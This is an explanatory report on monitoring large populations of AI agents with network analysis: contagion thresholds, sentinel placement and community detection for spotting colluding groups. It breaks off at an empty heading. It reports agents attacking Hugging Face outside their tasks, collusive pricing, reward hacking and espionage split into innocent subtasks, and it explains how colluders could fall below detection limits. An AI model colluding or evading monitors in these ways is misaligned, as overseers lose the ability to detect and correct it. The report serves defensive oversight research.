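# Network analysis for monitoring large populations of AI agents

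## What it means to monitor a population of AI agents as a network

Network analysis studies systems as nodes joined by edges, such as people joined by friendships, banks by loans, or power stations by transmission lines. Epidemiologists use it to track how a disease spreads through a town, and social media companies use it to find rings of fake accounts. In the last two years, AI safety researchers have proposed using it on AI agents, which now work in large numbers on the same websites, files and tools. They hope that a map of which agents affect which others would reveal problems that nobody could find by checking the agents one at a time, but it is still unsettled whether it would.

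In this report, an AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions with tools rather than only answering questions. It works in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, divides this loop into planning, acting, observing the result and repeating. For example, a coding agent reads a bug report, edits a file, runs the tests, checks which ones failed and edits again. Each running copy counts as a separate agent, so a thousand copies of one program are a thousand agents. Other definitions exist, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of such products, declines to choose among them.

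There seems to be no public count of how many agents are running together at any moment, but several figures give a sense of the scale. *Agent Swarm*, a product from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, puts up to 300 sub-agents on a single task. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, runs hundreds of agents at once on shared code. It had to write its own system to track their edits, which at peak records around 1,000 saved changes a second. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents on its management platform, Agent 365, since May, but a registered agent may be idle.

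The largest figures for agent populations are projections. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses expected shipments of memory chips to estimate how many agents the resulting hardware could run, counting one continuously running session as one agent. The full report, listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, gives 33 to 171 million at once on the strongest models, using memory shipped through 2027. With a cheaper model, the central estimate is about 1.9 billion. These figures are limits set by hardware and don't measure how many agents will be in contact with each other. The best evidence on contact is more modest. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting their agents, although the agents were still coming into contact in documents, calendars and codebases.

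### How one agent affects another

Direct messages are the most obvious channel. For example, a lead agent splits a job, sends the parts to worker agents and collects their answers. Agents can also post publicly without knowing who will read their posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, points out that many of the network's members have tools and memory, so an instruction in a post may lead to an action elsewhere.

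Agents can affect each other through shared files and tools without sending messages. One agent changes a document, and another acts on the new version an hour later. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how a single compromised agent can set off harmful actions across a system through shared storage and permissions, with no negotiation between the agents. Agents can also affect each other through markets. A trading agent that moves a price changes the situation of every other agent that trades at that price, and pricing agents may settle into keeping prices high without communicating.

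Agents can also be linked by their underlying model, even if nothing passes between them. Training a leading model is so expensive that few organisations can do it, so many agents run on the same handful of models. If one of those models has a flaw, agents that have never been in contact can all fail at about the same time. Engineers call this common-cause failure, which means that many agents fail together because they share a model, task or tool. It can look very much like contagion, in which a fault passes from one agent to another through contact. But cutting the connections between agents stops only contagion, and does not fix a flaw that all of them had from the start.

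### From a log to a network

An interaction network represents agents as nodes and their messages, replies or shared resources as edges. Real systems record logs, so someone has to build the network from them. In a hypothetical example, an office has five agents, A to E, and two shared files, a price list and a set of meeting notes.

| Time | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | sends a message to B |
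| 9:01 | A | sends a message to C |
| 9:04 | D | writes to the price list |
| 9:06 | B | reads the price list |
| 9:07 | E | reads the price list |
| 9:10 | C | writes to the meeting notes |
| 9:12 | E | reads the meeting notes |

If an edge means "sent a message", the map has two edges, A–B and A–C. Agent A looks like the coordinator, and D and E have no connections at all. If an edge means "used the same file", the price list joins B, D and E to one another and the notes join C to E, which makes four edges, none of them in the message map. A node's degree is the number of other nodes it is connected to, and the degrees change completely:

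| Agent | Degree, message edges | Degree, file edges |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 3 |

Suppose D writes a wrong price, and B and E both read it and send out bad quotes. On the message map, two unconnected agents have failed at about the same time, which looks like coincidence or a shared flaw. The file map contains the real route, from D to B and from D to E, but it also contains a false edge between B and E, which only read the file and passed nothing to each other. An analyst can remove the false edge by drawing arrows from each writer to each later reader, if the log separates reads from writes and records their times.

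In a worse case, A's message to C carries a malicious instruction, C copies it into the notes, and E reads the notes and obeys. The path from A to E goes through a message and then a file, so only a map with both kinds of edge contains the whole path.

Counting every possible relationship as an edge doesn't work either. A file that n agents use produces n(n−1)/2 "same file" edges, so a thousand agents opening one popular manual produce 499,500 of them, nearly all meaningless. An edge for "runs on the same model" would join all five office agents to each other, which wouldn't help tell them apart. The model is still worth recording, but as a label on each node. Every later result about networks of agents depends on which relationships the analyst counts as edges, and two analysts with the same log can in good faith draw different networks.

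### What the monitor is looking for

Two kinds of problem arise in such networks. In harmful coordination, agents fit their actions to one another to bring about something that the people they work for, or the people they affect, have good reason to reject. A ring of pricing agents that keeps prices high is an example, and every agent in it may be working perfectly. In failure propagation, a fault such as an error, a false claim or a planted instruction passes from agent to agent. D's wrong price spread this way, though no one planned it. An analyst looking at the pricing ring wants to know which agents belong together, while an analyst tracing the wrong price wants to know how far it has travelled and where it will go next.

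*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which errors built up gradually. The language model GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles repeatedly, in a different style each time, and was tested after each rewrite on whether it could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, or roughly five points per rewrite. An editor checking any single rewrite could easily miss a loss that small. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the figures are no guide to how agents perform now, but small losses add up along a chain whichever model is used.

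Coordination is usually what the customer paid for. Moonshot AI advertises its swarm as about 4.5 times faster than one agent working alone, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes the leading labs building systems of cooperating agents on purpose. A detector that flagged all coordination would therefore raise alarms constantly. Secrecy is also a poor guide to collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests whether a monitor can find the colluders hidden in some groups of agents that must reach a joint decision. Its test set includes agents who coordinate honestly in a private channel and others who refuse an instruction to collude. On a map of messages, honest and dishonest private channels look the same, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of what the agents said or what happened as a result.

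### Where the proposal comes from

The current idea of monitoring agents as a network comes largely from the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems. The report sorts multi-agent failures into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to work together; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not. It lists network effects as one of seven conditions that make such failures more likely. The main concern about network effects is that a system can function as intended "locally" while contributing to significant harms "globally". The report therefore recommends monitoring whole networks as well as the systems in them, and tracking things like the share of interactions that take place between AIs,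 the appearance of clusters of agents, and how central the AI nodes have become.

This was a research agenda, written when groups of advanced agents were, by the report's own account, still rare. Funding for such research followed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties* calls for work on correlated failures and on which network structures are robust or fragile. In June 2026 the foundation, with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British funding agency ARIA, announced a fund of up to $10 million for the safety of interacting agents, in grants of up to $1 million. One of its four areas, *The Science of Agent Networks*, covers cascading failures, attacks that pass between agents, and tasks that agents split up to get past per-agent filters. Another covers methods for monitoring agent populations already in use. The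 funders planned to choose grant recipients in autumn 2026, so most of the work is still to come.

### Whether watching each agent is enough

Per-agent monitoring means checking each agent's actions or reasoning separately. Population-level monitoring means looking for patterns across many agents that may not appear in any single agent's record. The argument for adding it is that a harmful project can consist entirely of steps that look innocent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes one such case, a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hacking group used Anthropic's model Claude to split an espionage operation into harmless-looking subtasks, then gave them to other Claude agents.

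*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that agents that are each safe on every input can form an unsafe system when joined. It models a system as a set of agents, each with its own memory and computer, that can send each other messages, and it constructs pairs of agents for which this happens. A simple analogue is one agent that can read customer records but cannot reach the internet, and another that can reach the internet but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can if they are able to communicate. The theorem establishes that such pairs exist, not how often they occur in practice.

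The case against network-level monitoring starts with how much per-agent monitoring already covers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, under 0.1% of traffic falls outside its internal agent monitoring. It also reports that Anthropic tested its training monitors on known reward hacks (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task) and found that they reliably caught around 90%. These figures are good, but OpenAI's measures the share of activity its monitoring reads, not the share of problems it finds, and Anthropic's doesn't cover unknown reward hacks.

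Group misconduct can also be visible in a single agent's record. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI test agents used an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt (2026). METR (2026), which investigated with Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, found transcripts in which agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. A monitor could have flagged the misconduct from one such transcript. *AI: the swarm is here* (2026), an essay by a co-author of a paper in *Science* on malicious AI swarms, however, treats the same incident as a warning that a group can store its strategy across many agents and files, with no single trace containing all of it.

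Some people doubt that interaction between AI agents poses a special danger. The forum post *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, which predates today's agents, found little compelling explanation of why interactions among many well-aligned AIs should produce a catastrophe. A commenter on the post thought multiple AIs were more a matter for governance than for technical alignment research. These doubts are about catastrophe and don't rule out harms such as wrong prices and espionage. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that well-aligned agents don't necessarily form a well-aligned collective, but grants that making individual agents safer is likely to make the collective safer.

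If 20 agents take part in a scheme and a mediocre per-agent monitor has an independent 10% chance of flagging each one, it misses all 20 with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. Large conspiracies would then be easy to catch, because the monitor would usually flag at least one member, and one flagged agent can be enough to start an investigation. But this calculation assumes that each agent's record contains something to flag, which may not be true if someone has split the task into innocent pieces. It also assumes that the misses are independent. If the agents are 20 copies of one model under one monitor, their misses are far from independent, since whatever gets past the monitor once will probably get past it every time. Population-level monitoring, for its part, requires somebody to hold the records of all 20 agents in one place, and quite possibly nobody does when the agents belong to different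 companies.

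## Models of how failures and behaviours spread through a network

A monitor with every record in one place still needs a way to tell a harmless run of errors from one that is about to grow. Epidemiologists do this for diseases by estimating how many more people each patient infects. Computer scientists borrowed the method for computer viruses in the early 1990s, and physicists later adapted it to networks. It works fairly well for AI agents if one contact is enough to pass the fault on.

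### From computer viruses to networks

Xu, Lu and Xu (2012), in *Push- and Pull-based Epidemic Spreading in Networks*, credit Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White with starting the study of computer-virus dynamics in 1991, by adapting models of biological epidemics. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, summarise the approach, which treats each computer as either infected or not. Each day an infected computer has some chance of infecting another, and some chance that its owner finds the virus and removes it, after which the computer can catch it again. The virus can spread if the infection rate is higher than the removal rate, and dies out if it is lower. The epidemic threshold is the point where the two rates are equal.

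IBM had collected virus reports from several hundred thousand PCs for six years. Fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses had ever appeared in a real incident, and even the most common infected only a small percentage of machines. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the epidemic threshold. The viruses that did spread grew more slowly than they would have if contacts were random. White and colleagues attributed the slow growth to local sharing. People mostly swapped disks with the same few others, so a virus often reached computers that already had it.

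*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) offered a different explanation for why computer viruses stayed rare without disappearing. In reports from 1996 to 2000, two of the three main types had a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months, although anti-virus software was usually available within days or weeks. Under the older models, viruses could persist at such low levels only if every one was barely above the threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated infection on a scale-free network, in which most nodes have few connections and a few have very many, with no upper limit as the network grows. They found no threshold, so even a very weak virus persists, though at a very low level. For their simulated network, where the average degree was 6, their approximate formula gives 7% of nodes infected when the infection rate is a tenth of the cure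 rate, and about 0.25% when it is a twentieth.

The epidemic threshold disappears only when hubs can grow without limit. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, show that the threshold returns when highly connected nodes are rare enough. Any real population of agents has a largest hub, so it should have a threshold too, though perhaps a low one.

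### Calculating the reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects. Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, worked out in 2002 when a large outbreak becomes possible on a network with any given mix of degrees. Newman's model differs from the virus models in one respect: a node that recovers cannot catch the infection again. For agents, this would describe a fault that someone repairs for good. Newman's result is equivalent to the condition that R is above 1, where

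R = T × (mean of k² − mean of k) / (mean of k)

Here k is an agent's degree, and T is the chance that an affected agent passes the fault along a given edge before someone repairs it.

The squares appear because faults reach hubs more often. An agent with 105 connections has 21 times as many edges as an agent with 5, so a fault travelling along edges reaches it 21 times as often. The same effect explains the "friendship paradox", that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. The review *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (Lee and Jo, 2026) gives the average degree of a node reached along a random edge as the mean of k² divided by the mean of k. Newman's formula subtracts one from this, since the fault can't reach a new agent along the edge it arrived on, and multiplies the result by T.

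Suppose that T is 0.1 and every agent has degree 6. A newly affected agent has five other edges, so R = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the fault dies out. Now suppose that 99% of agents have degree 5 and 1% have degree 105. T is still 0.1 and the mean degree is still 6, but the mean of k² rises from 36 to 135, so R = 0.1 × (135 − 6)/6 = 2.15 and the fault can grow.

Counting edges gives the same figure. Every 100 agents in the second network have 600 edge-ends, of which 495 belong to ordinary agents and 105 to the hub. A fault that crosses an edge therefore reaches an ordinary agent, with 4 onward edges, 82.5% of the time and a hub, with 104 onward edges, 17.5% of the time. The average is 21.5 onward edges, and the fault crosses a tenth of them, so R is 2.15. If the operators made the hubs immune, R would fall to 0.1 × 0.825 × 4 = 0.33. Making a random 1% of agents immune would only lower it to about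 2.13.

A fault can die out even when R is above 1. By Newman's equations, about 88% of outbreaks that start at a random agent in this network die out while still small. The other 12% grow large, each reaching about 12% of all agents, including 92% of the hubs but only 11% of the ordinary agents. Seeing several faults die out is therefore only weak evidence that the network is safe. The first few cases can also make a fault seem less contagious than it is, because a randomly chosen first agent passes it to only 0.6 others on average (T times the mean degree), while an agent that caught it from another passes it to 2.15.

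Faster repair lowers T. If a faulty agent has a 1% chance each minute of passing on its fault over a given edge, and its operator repairs it after ten minutes, T is 1 − 0.99^10, or 0.096. Repairing it after five minutes reduces T to 0.049. In the network with hubs, that would cut R from 2.06 to 1.05, so halving the repair time would almost stop the spread without changing the network.

### What the formula assumes

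Newman's derivation assumes that nodes with fixed degrees are connected at random, so in a large network two neighbours of the same node are almost never connected to each other. Office agents that share files instead form tight groups, in which a fault keeps returning to agents that have already had it. This local sharing, which White and colleagues described, usually makes the formula overstate the spread. For networks where all the connections are known, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie (2006) give a different test in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*. An outbreak that starts small stays small if the cure rate divided by the infection rate is larger than the network's spectral radius, which an analyst can compute from the list of edges.

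Another assumption, which may fail for agents, is that a hub is as likely as any other node to pass a fault along each of its edges. If a hub with 105 connections has time to write to only a few of them, its extra edges matter much less. Newman considers the case in which T falls in proportion to degree, so that no agent affects more than one other on average, and finds that large outbreaks are then impossible. An analyst needs to know how many agents act on what each hub sends, and the hub's number of connections can be a poor estimate of this.

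*Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* re-examined Newman's method for the case where some nodes stay infectious longer than others, and confirmed that it gives the correct threshold and final size of a large outbreak. Ignoring the network altogether can put the threshold far too high. In one of Newman's examples, the threshold value of T is 0.329, but a model in which everyone mixes with everyone puts it at 0.558. An analyst who used the second figure would wrongly think the population safe when T was between the two.

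### When one contact is not enough

Everything so far describes simple contagion, in which a single contact can be enough. D's wrong price in the office example spread this way, since B needed to read it only once. Other behaviours spread to an agent only after several of its neighbours have adopted them. An agent may ignore one neighbour that skips a safety check but copy the shortcut after seeing three do it.

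In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) studied a rule under which each node switches when at least a given fraction of its neighbours have switched, and never switches back. If the fraction is 18%, a node with 5 neighbours switches after one of them does, a node with 6 needs two, and a hub with 105 needs 19. Watts calls a node vulnerable if one neighbour is enough to switch it. He shows that a single switch can set off a very large cascade only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network.

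Under this rule, no agent is vulnerable in the example network where every agent has degree 6, so a single failure does not spread. In the other network, where 99% of agents have degree 5, nearly all are vulnerable and a cascade can spread through the population. The hubs are not the reason this time, because a network in which every agent had degree 5 would be just as exposed. More connections help a fault to spread under simple contagion, but under a threshold rule they can also protect an agent, since each neighbour counts for less. A hub is therefore hard to switch, but if it fails first, it can switch its many vulnerable neighbours.

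Watts's cascade condition is exact only for infinitely large networks. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports large cascades in finite simulations where the condition rules them out. They occur when two switched nodes share a neighbour that neither could have switched alone. So an analyst shouldn't treat a population as safe because it doesn't meet the condition.

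Sociologists use the term complex contagion for behaviour that needs reinforcement from several sources to spread. *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested this idea on 1,528 people, who could see whether their assigned "health buddies" had joined an online health forum. Some were in clustered networks, where a person's buddies were also each other's buddies, and others were in random networks with the same number of buddies each. The behaviour reached 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were more likely to join after a second invitation than after one, and more likely still after a third. Some joined after only one, so reinforcement helped but was not necessary.

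The experiment used small networks of 98 to 144 people making a choice that took little effort or risk, and AI agents may well respond to repetition differently. But it shows that clustering can speed up one type of spread and slow down another. For simple contagion, a monitor should focus on hubs and on the edges that link distant groups. For complex contagion, it should look inside tight groups and record how many separate sources each agent had heard from before it changed its behaviour. Agent logs often contain that number, and checking it is one way to find out which type of contagion is under way.

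### Where to place sentinels

Reading everything that every agent does may cost too much, so a monitor might instead watch a few agents closely, called sentinels, and treat trouble in any of them as a warning. If the monitor watches 1% of agents, chosen at random, the chance that n affected agents include no sentinel is 0.99^n. This falls below 5% when n reaches 299, so about 300 agents must be affected before there is a 95% chance that at least one is a sentinel. That number hardly depends on the size of the population, so the warning would come early among ten million agents but too late in a single office. The calculation also assumes that the monitor recognises the fault every time it sees it. If it recognises only half the cases, about 600 agents must be affected to give the same chance of detection.

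Hubs have more contacts than other nodes, so they make better sentinels for simple contagion. In the network where 1% of nodes are hubs, each transmission has a 17.5% chance of reaching a hub.

| Which 1% of agents the monitor watches | Agents affected by contact before a 95% chance of reaching a sentinel |
|---|---|
| Random agents | about 300 |
| Random neighbours of random agents | about 80 |
| All the hubs | 16 |

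Finding the hubs requires a map of the network, but a monitor can do without one by picking agents at random, asking each for one of its contacts and watching the contacts. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, tested this method at Harvard during the 2009 flu season. They followed 319 randomly chosen students and 425 students whom the first group had named as friends. Measured by clinic diagnoses, the epidemic ran 14.7 days earlier among the friends, and the gap was already statistically significant 46 days before the epidemic peaked. Measured by self-reported symptoms, the friends were only 3.2 days ahead, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on how one detects cases. Students' ratings of their own popularity did not identify those who fell ill early. For agents, this suggests using other agents' logs to choose which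 ones to watch, rather than each agent's account of itself.

An analyst with a full map of the network and a record of past outbreaks can do better still. If the two largest hubs have the same neighbours, watching both may add little, because the second would mostly repeat the first one's warnings. Analysts therefore usually add sentinels one at a time, each time choosing the one that would have caught the most outbreaks the others missed. For a fixed number of sentinels, this method is guaranteed to catch at least 63% as many past outbreaks as the best possible choice.

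Hubs make poor sentinels when behaviour spreads by threshold. Under the 18% rule, a hub with 105 neighbours switches only after 19 of them have, by which time the cascade is well under way. Splitting the sentinels between hubs and small, tightly connected groups seems sensible when the type of contagion is unknown.

### Contagion or common cause

All of these methods assume that something passes between the agents, but a common-cause failure can produce nearly the same record. For example, 100 of 1,000 agents might run a faulty version of a model and work mostly with one another. Each of the 100 fails when it first handles a certain date format, which happens at a random moment within the same hour. Nothing passes between them, but the log still looks like that of an infection. Failures begin with one agent, appear next among its neighbours and stay in one part of the network. An agent with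 a failed neighbour is also far more likely to fail soon than an agent without one.

If the log records model versions, the analyst can compare agents that run the same version, and the apparent contagion largely disappears. The problem is harder when nobody recorded the shared trait, such as a bad line that several teams copied into their agents' instructions. Agents with similar jobs tend to have both similar instructions and frequent contact, so a record of who failed and when, however large, can't in general separate the effect of contact from the effect of similarity.

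Reports of a problem can surge because more people are looking for it. White and colleagues describe how news coverage of the Michelangelo virus, which was due to destroy data on 6 March 1992, led huge numbers of people to check their computers. Reports of viruses of all kinds reached record levels in the two weeks before that date, then fell below normal for a few months. The surge came from people finding infections that were already there, not from viruses spreading faster. A company that searches its agents' logs after a well-publicised incident should expect a similar jump in reported problems.

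If an agent failed before it had any direct or indirect contact with an affected agent, it didn't catch the fault from one. Contagion should also follow the direction of the edges, from the agent that wrote a file to the agents that later read it. If failures are just as common in the opposite direction, a shared cause is more likely. Christakis and Fowler propose taking the curve for their random group as the general trend and the gap between their two groups' curves as evidence of spread through the network. This works less well if hubs differ in other ways. A busy agent with many contacts probably also handles more tasks, so it would meet a shared flaw earlier than most even if nothing were spreading.

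Experiments give much stronger evidence. Centola assigned people to their places in the network at random, so similar people were no more likely to be connected than others. He also used a forum that nobody outside the experiment could join, so advertising or news could not explain who signed up. Agents are in some ways easier to experiment on than people, because an operator can often restart them from the same state. The operator could run the same agents on the same tasks with their messages blocked. If the failures still happened, messages were not necessary. In a live system, the operator could delay a random half of the messages by an hour. Failures that spread by message would then arrive later in the delayed half, while failures from a shared flaw would not. The drawback of both tests is that agents without their usual messages may do different work and so run into different faults.

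### A model that combines the two

*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) combines contagion and a common source in one model. The nodes are people, who pass false beliefs to one another. Each person also gets some of their information from a single AI system, which trains on what people say. An error can therefore spread from person to person, reach the AI and return to everyone at once. Bos and Bosi show that the long-run behaviour depends on a single amplification factor, which they compare to the reproduction number. Errors fade if this factor is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The paper is theoretical and has no data.

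Their condition for errors to fade can be written as

(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

where δ is the share of error that people catch by checking, μ is the share of information that comes from the AI, α is how much people amplify errors when they pass them on, and κ is the share of the AI's errors that a regulator filters out. Bos and Bosi conclude that the more people rely on AI, the more filtering is necessary, as long as the human network would be stable by itself.

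The paper's formula doesn't support this. If the human network is stable, (1 − δ)α is below 1, and the condition holds for every value of μ even without filtering (κ = 0). Filtering is needed only when errors would grow without limit among people alone, and then the share that must be filtered falls as people rely more on AI. With α = 1.3 and δ = 0.1, for example, the regulator must filter 64% of the AI's errors if people get a fifth of their information from it, but only 8% if they get half. The AI limits the spread of errors because it replaces gossip and, in this model, does not amplify errors itself. An AI that did amplify them could easily reverse the result.

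### Warning signs before a tipping point

Slow recovery from errors is sometimes a sign that a population is close to a threshold. Bos and Bosi note that errors fade very slowly when the amplification factor is just below 1. Ecologists and climate scientists call this effect critical slowing down, and they look for it as a sign that a lake or an ice sheet may be about to tip into a new state. Because the system takes longer to recover from each disturbance, the effects of disturbances accumulate. Measurements then vary more, and each is more strongly correlated with the one before. The variance of the measurements is 1.33 times that of the disturbances if half of each disturbance remains at the next measurement, and 5.26 times if 90% remains.

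For faults among agents, a more direct sign is the average size of outbreaks. Newman's equations give it for the network in which every agent has degree 6:

| T | R | Average number of agents in an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 4.6 |
| 0.18 | 0.90 | 11.8 |
| 0.19 | 0.95 | 23.8 |

A rise in the average from 2 to 5 to 12 over several weeks would be good reason to act, even if every outbreak so far had ended without help. The monitor would first need to check that the rise wasn't due to the agents becoming busier or to its own improvement at finding faults.

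These warning signs appear only if the population approaches the threshold gradually. If a platform connects 1% of its agents to a hundred others overnight, R can go from 0.5 to around 2, even though the previous day's outbreaks still averaged about two agents. A faulty update that reaches every agent at once gives no warning either. Threshold cascades can be just as abrupt. In one set of Watts's simulations on densely connected networks, 999 of 1,000 random shocks caused no large cascade, and the remaining one caused a cascade that reached almost the entire network. Nothing distinguished that shock from the others beforehand. For sudden changes, it is safer to recalculate R from the planned connections before switching them on, which requires an estimate of T and each agent's degree but no history of outbreaks.

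## Methods for finding groups that act together

To find a ring of colluding agents, an analyst needs to know which agents belong together, which models of contagion don't show. The usual tool is community detection, which divides a network into communities, groups of nodes more densely connected to each other than to the rest of the network. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, call this an ill-defined problem because researchers have no agreed definition of a community and no standard way to check an algorithm's answer. The most common approach is to find the division with the highest score on a measure called modularity.

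### Modularity

Newman and Girvan proposed modularity in 2004. It compares the edges inside each community with the number expected by chance:

Q = sum over all communities of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

Here L is the number of edges in the whole network, l is the number inside the community, and d is the sum of its members' degrees. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the community. The second is the share expected there if edges joined nodes at random but every node kept its degree. The network has 2L edge-ends, and d of them belong to the community, so a random edge has both ends there with probability (d/2L)².

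If six agents form two triangles joined by one edge, the network has 7 edges. Each triangle has 3 edges inside it and a total degree of 7, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.18, to Q. Treating the triangles as two communities therefore gives a Q of 0.36, while treating all six agents as one community gives a Q of 0.

A large network has too many possible divisions to check each one. The Louvain algorithm instead starts with every node in its own community. It moves one node at a time to the community where it raises modularity (Q) most, until no move helps. It then collapses each community into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller network until Q stops rising.

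Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that the Louvain algorithm can produce communities whose parts are not connected to each other. The algorithm may move a node that connects two parts of a community into a different community, and it never considers separating the parts left behind. In tests on six real networks, up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected. A monitor that relied on Louvain could mistake two unrelated sets of agents for one coordinated group.

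Traag and colleagues designed the Leiden algorithm to replace Louvain. Before collapsing communities into single nodes, Leiden adds a step that divides each community into well-connected parts, so that later rounds can move the parts separately. It guarantees connected communities and is also much faster. On the hardest test network of 10 million nodes, Louvain's first pass took almost two and a half days, while Leiden's took less than ten minutes. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for populations of agents.

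### Groups that modularity misses or invents

Any method that maximises modularity can miss small groups, as Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007). In their example, 30 groups of five nodes form a ring. Every node is connected to all the others in its group, and a single edge joins each group to the next. The obvious division into 30 groups has a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs raises it to 0.888.

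This happens because the number of edges expected between two groups shrinks as the network grows. In this ring the expected number is 22 × 22/(2 × 330), or 0.73, so the single edge between neighbouring groups is more than expected by chance, and merging them raises modularity. With only 20 groups in the ring, the expected number would be 1.1 and the groups would stay separate. In general, two groups joined by an edge are at risk of being merged if each has fewer than about √(L/2) edges inside it.

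For a million agents with an average degree of 6, that limit is about 1,225 edges. A ring of 100 agents, each with six contacts inside the ring, has only 300 internal edges, so it could easily be merged into a larger community. Fortunato and Barthélemy also examined published results for a network of about 410,000 Amazon products and estimated that over 95% of its communities were small enough to be several groups merged together.

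An analyst can search again inside each community, but Fortunato and Barthélemy warn that this isn't a safe procedure. Traag and colleagues describe replacing modularity with a score that compares each group's density with a fixed value. The size of the whole network no longer matters, but the analyst has to know in advance how dense a harmful group would be.

Maximizing modularity also produces groups in networks that have none. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral considered a network of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of being connected. The best division into seven groups typically has about 36 edges inside each group, while a random division would have about 8. The difference comes entirely from choosing the best of so many possible divisions.

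*Modularity maximization considered harmful* (Peixoto, 2021) gives a similar example. In a random network of 1,000 nodes with five edges each, modularity maximization found 15 communities that looked quite distinct. Peixoto also randomised the edges of 263 real networks. The number of communities stayed in the same range, although the randomised versions had no real groups.

### The stochastic block model and its detection limit

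Peixoto recommends fitting a model of how the network formed. In the stochastic block model, every node belongs to a hidden group, and the chance of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. The analyst looks for the groups that best explain the observed edges, with a penalty for adding groups that the data don't support. On a test network built with 30 communities, maximising modularity found 18, and fitting a block model found all 30.

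Block models can also find groups whose members rarely connect to each other but connect to the rest of the network in similar ways. This could help detect agents that collude through a shared file and never exchange messages. But no single method is best for every network, as *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) notes in its comparison of 16 methods.

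Some groups are too faint for any method. Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks*, worked out where the limit lies. For two groups of equal size, an algorithm can recover the division only if

|c_in − c_out| > 2√c

Here c is the average degree. The rates c_in and c_out are the chances of an edge within a group and between groups, each multiplied by the number of nodes. Each group contains half the nodes, so an agent has on average c_in/2 contacts in its own group and c_out/2 in the other. If c is 6, the difference between the rates must exceed 2√6, or 4.9:

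| c_in | c_out | Contacts in own group | Contacts in other group | Difference in rates | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 | Yes |

In the first row, agents have twice as many contacts inside their group as outside it, but no algorithm can distinguish the groups using only the map, because chance variation in who contacts whom hides the pattern.

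Equivalently, the share of contacts inside the group must exceed 1/2 + 1/(2√c). This threshold is 70% when agents have 6 contacts each and 55% when they have 100, so a longer log helps if it reveals new contacts and not just repeats of old ones. However, a small number of extra contacts can be enough to evade detection. If every agent in the second row gained one more contact in the other group, the inside share would fall to 64%, below the 69% needed with 7 contacts each, and the groups would become undetectable.

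*A Proof Of The Block Model Threshold Conjecture* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2013) proved that above the threshold, an efficient algorithm can assign nodes to groups better than chance in very large networks. This is far from identifying every member. Spectral methods find groups from the eigenvectors of a table of connections, and researchers have also tried them on coalitions of AI agents. These methods can fail even above the threshold, because a few nodes with many connections distort the eigenvectors.

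With q equal groups, the right-hand side becomes q√c. *Information-theoretic thresholds for community detection in sparse networks* (Banks, Moore and colleagues, 2016) shows that detection is sometimes possible below this level when there are 11 or more groups, but the algorithm it uses takes exponential time, so it is impractical for large networks. None of these formulas applies directly to 100 colluders among a million agents, because the groups are so unequal in size. The formulas also assume that the map is the only evidence, so a monitor that can read the messages may do better.

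### Why a community is not evidence of coordination

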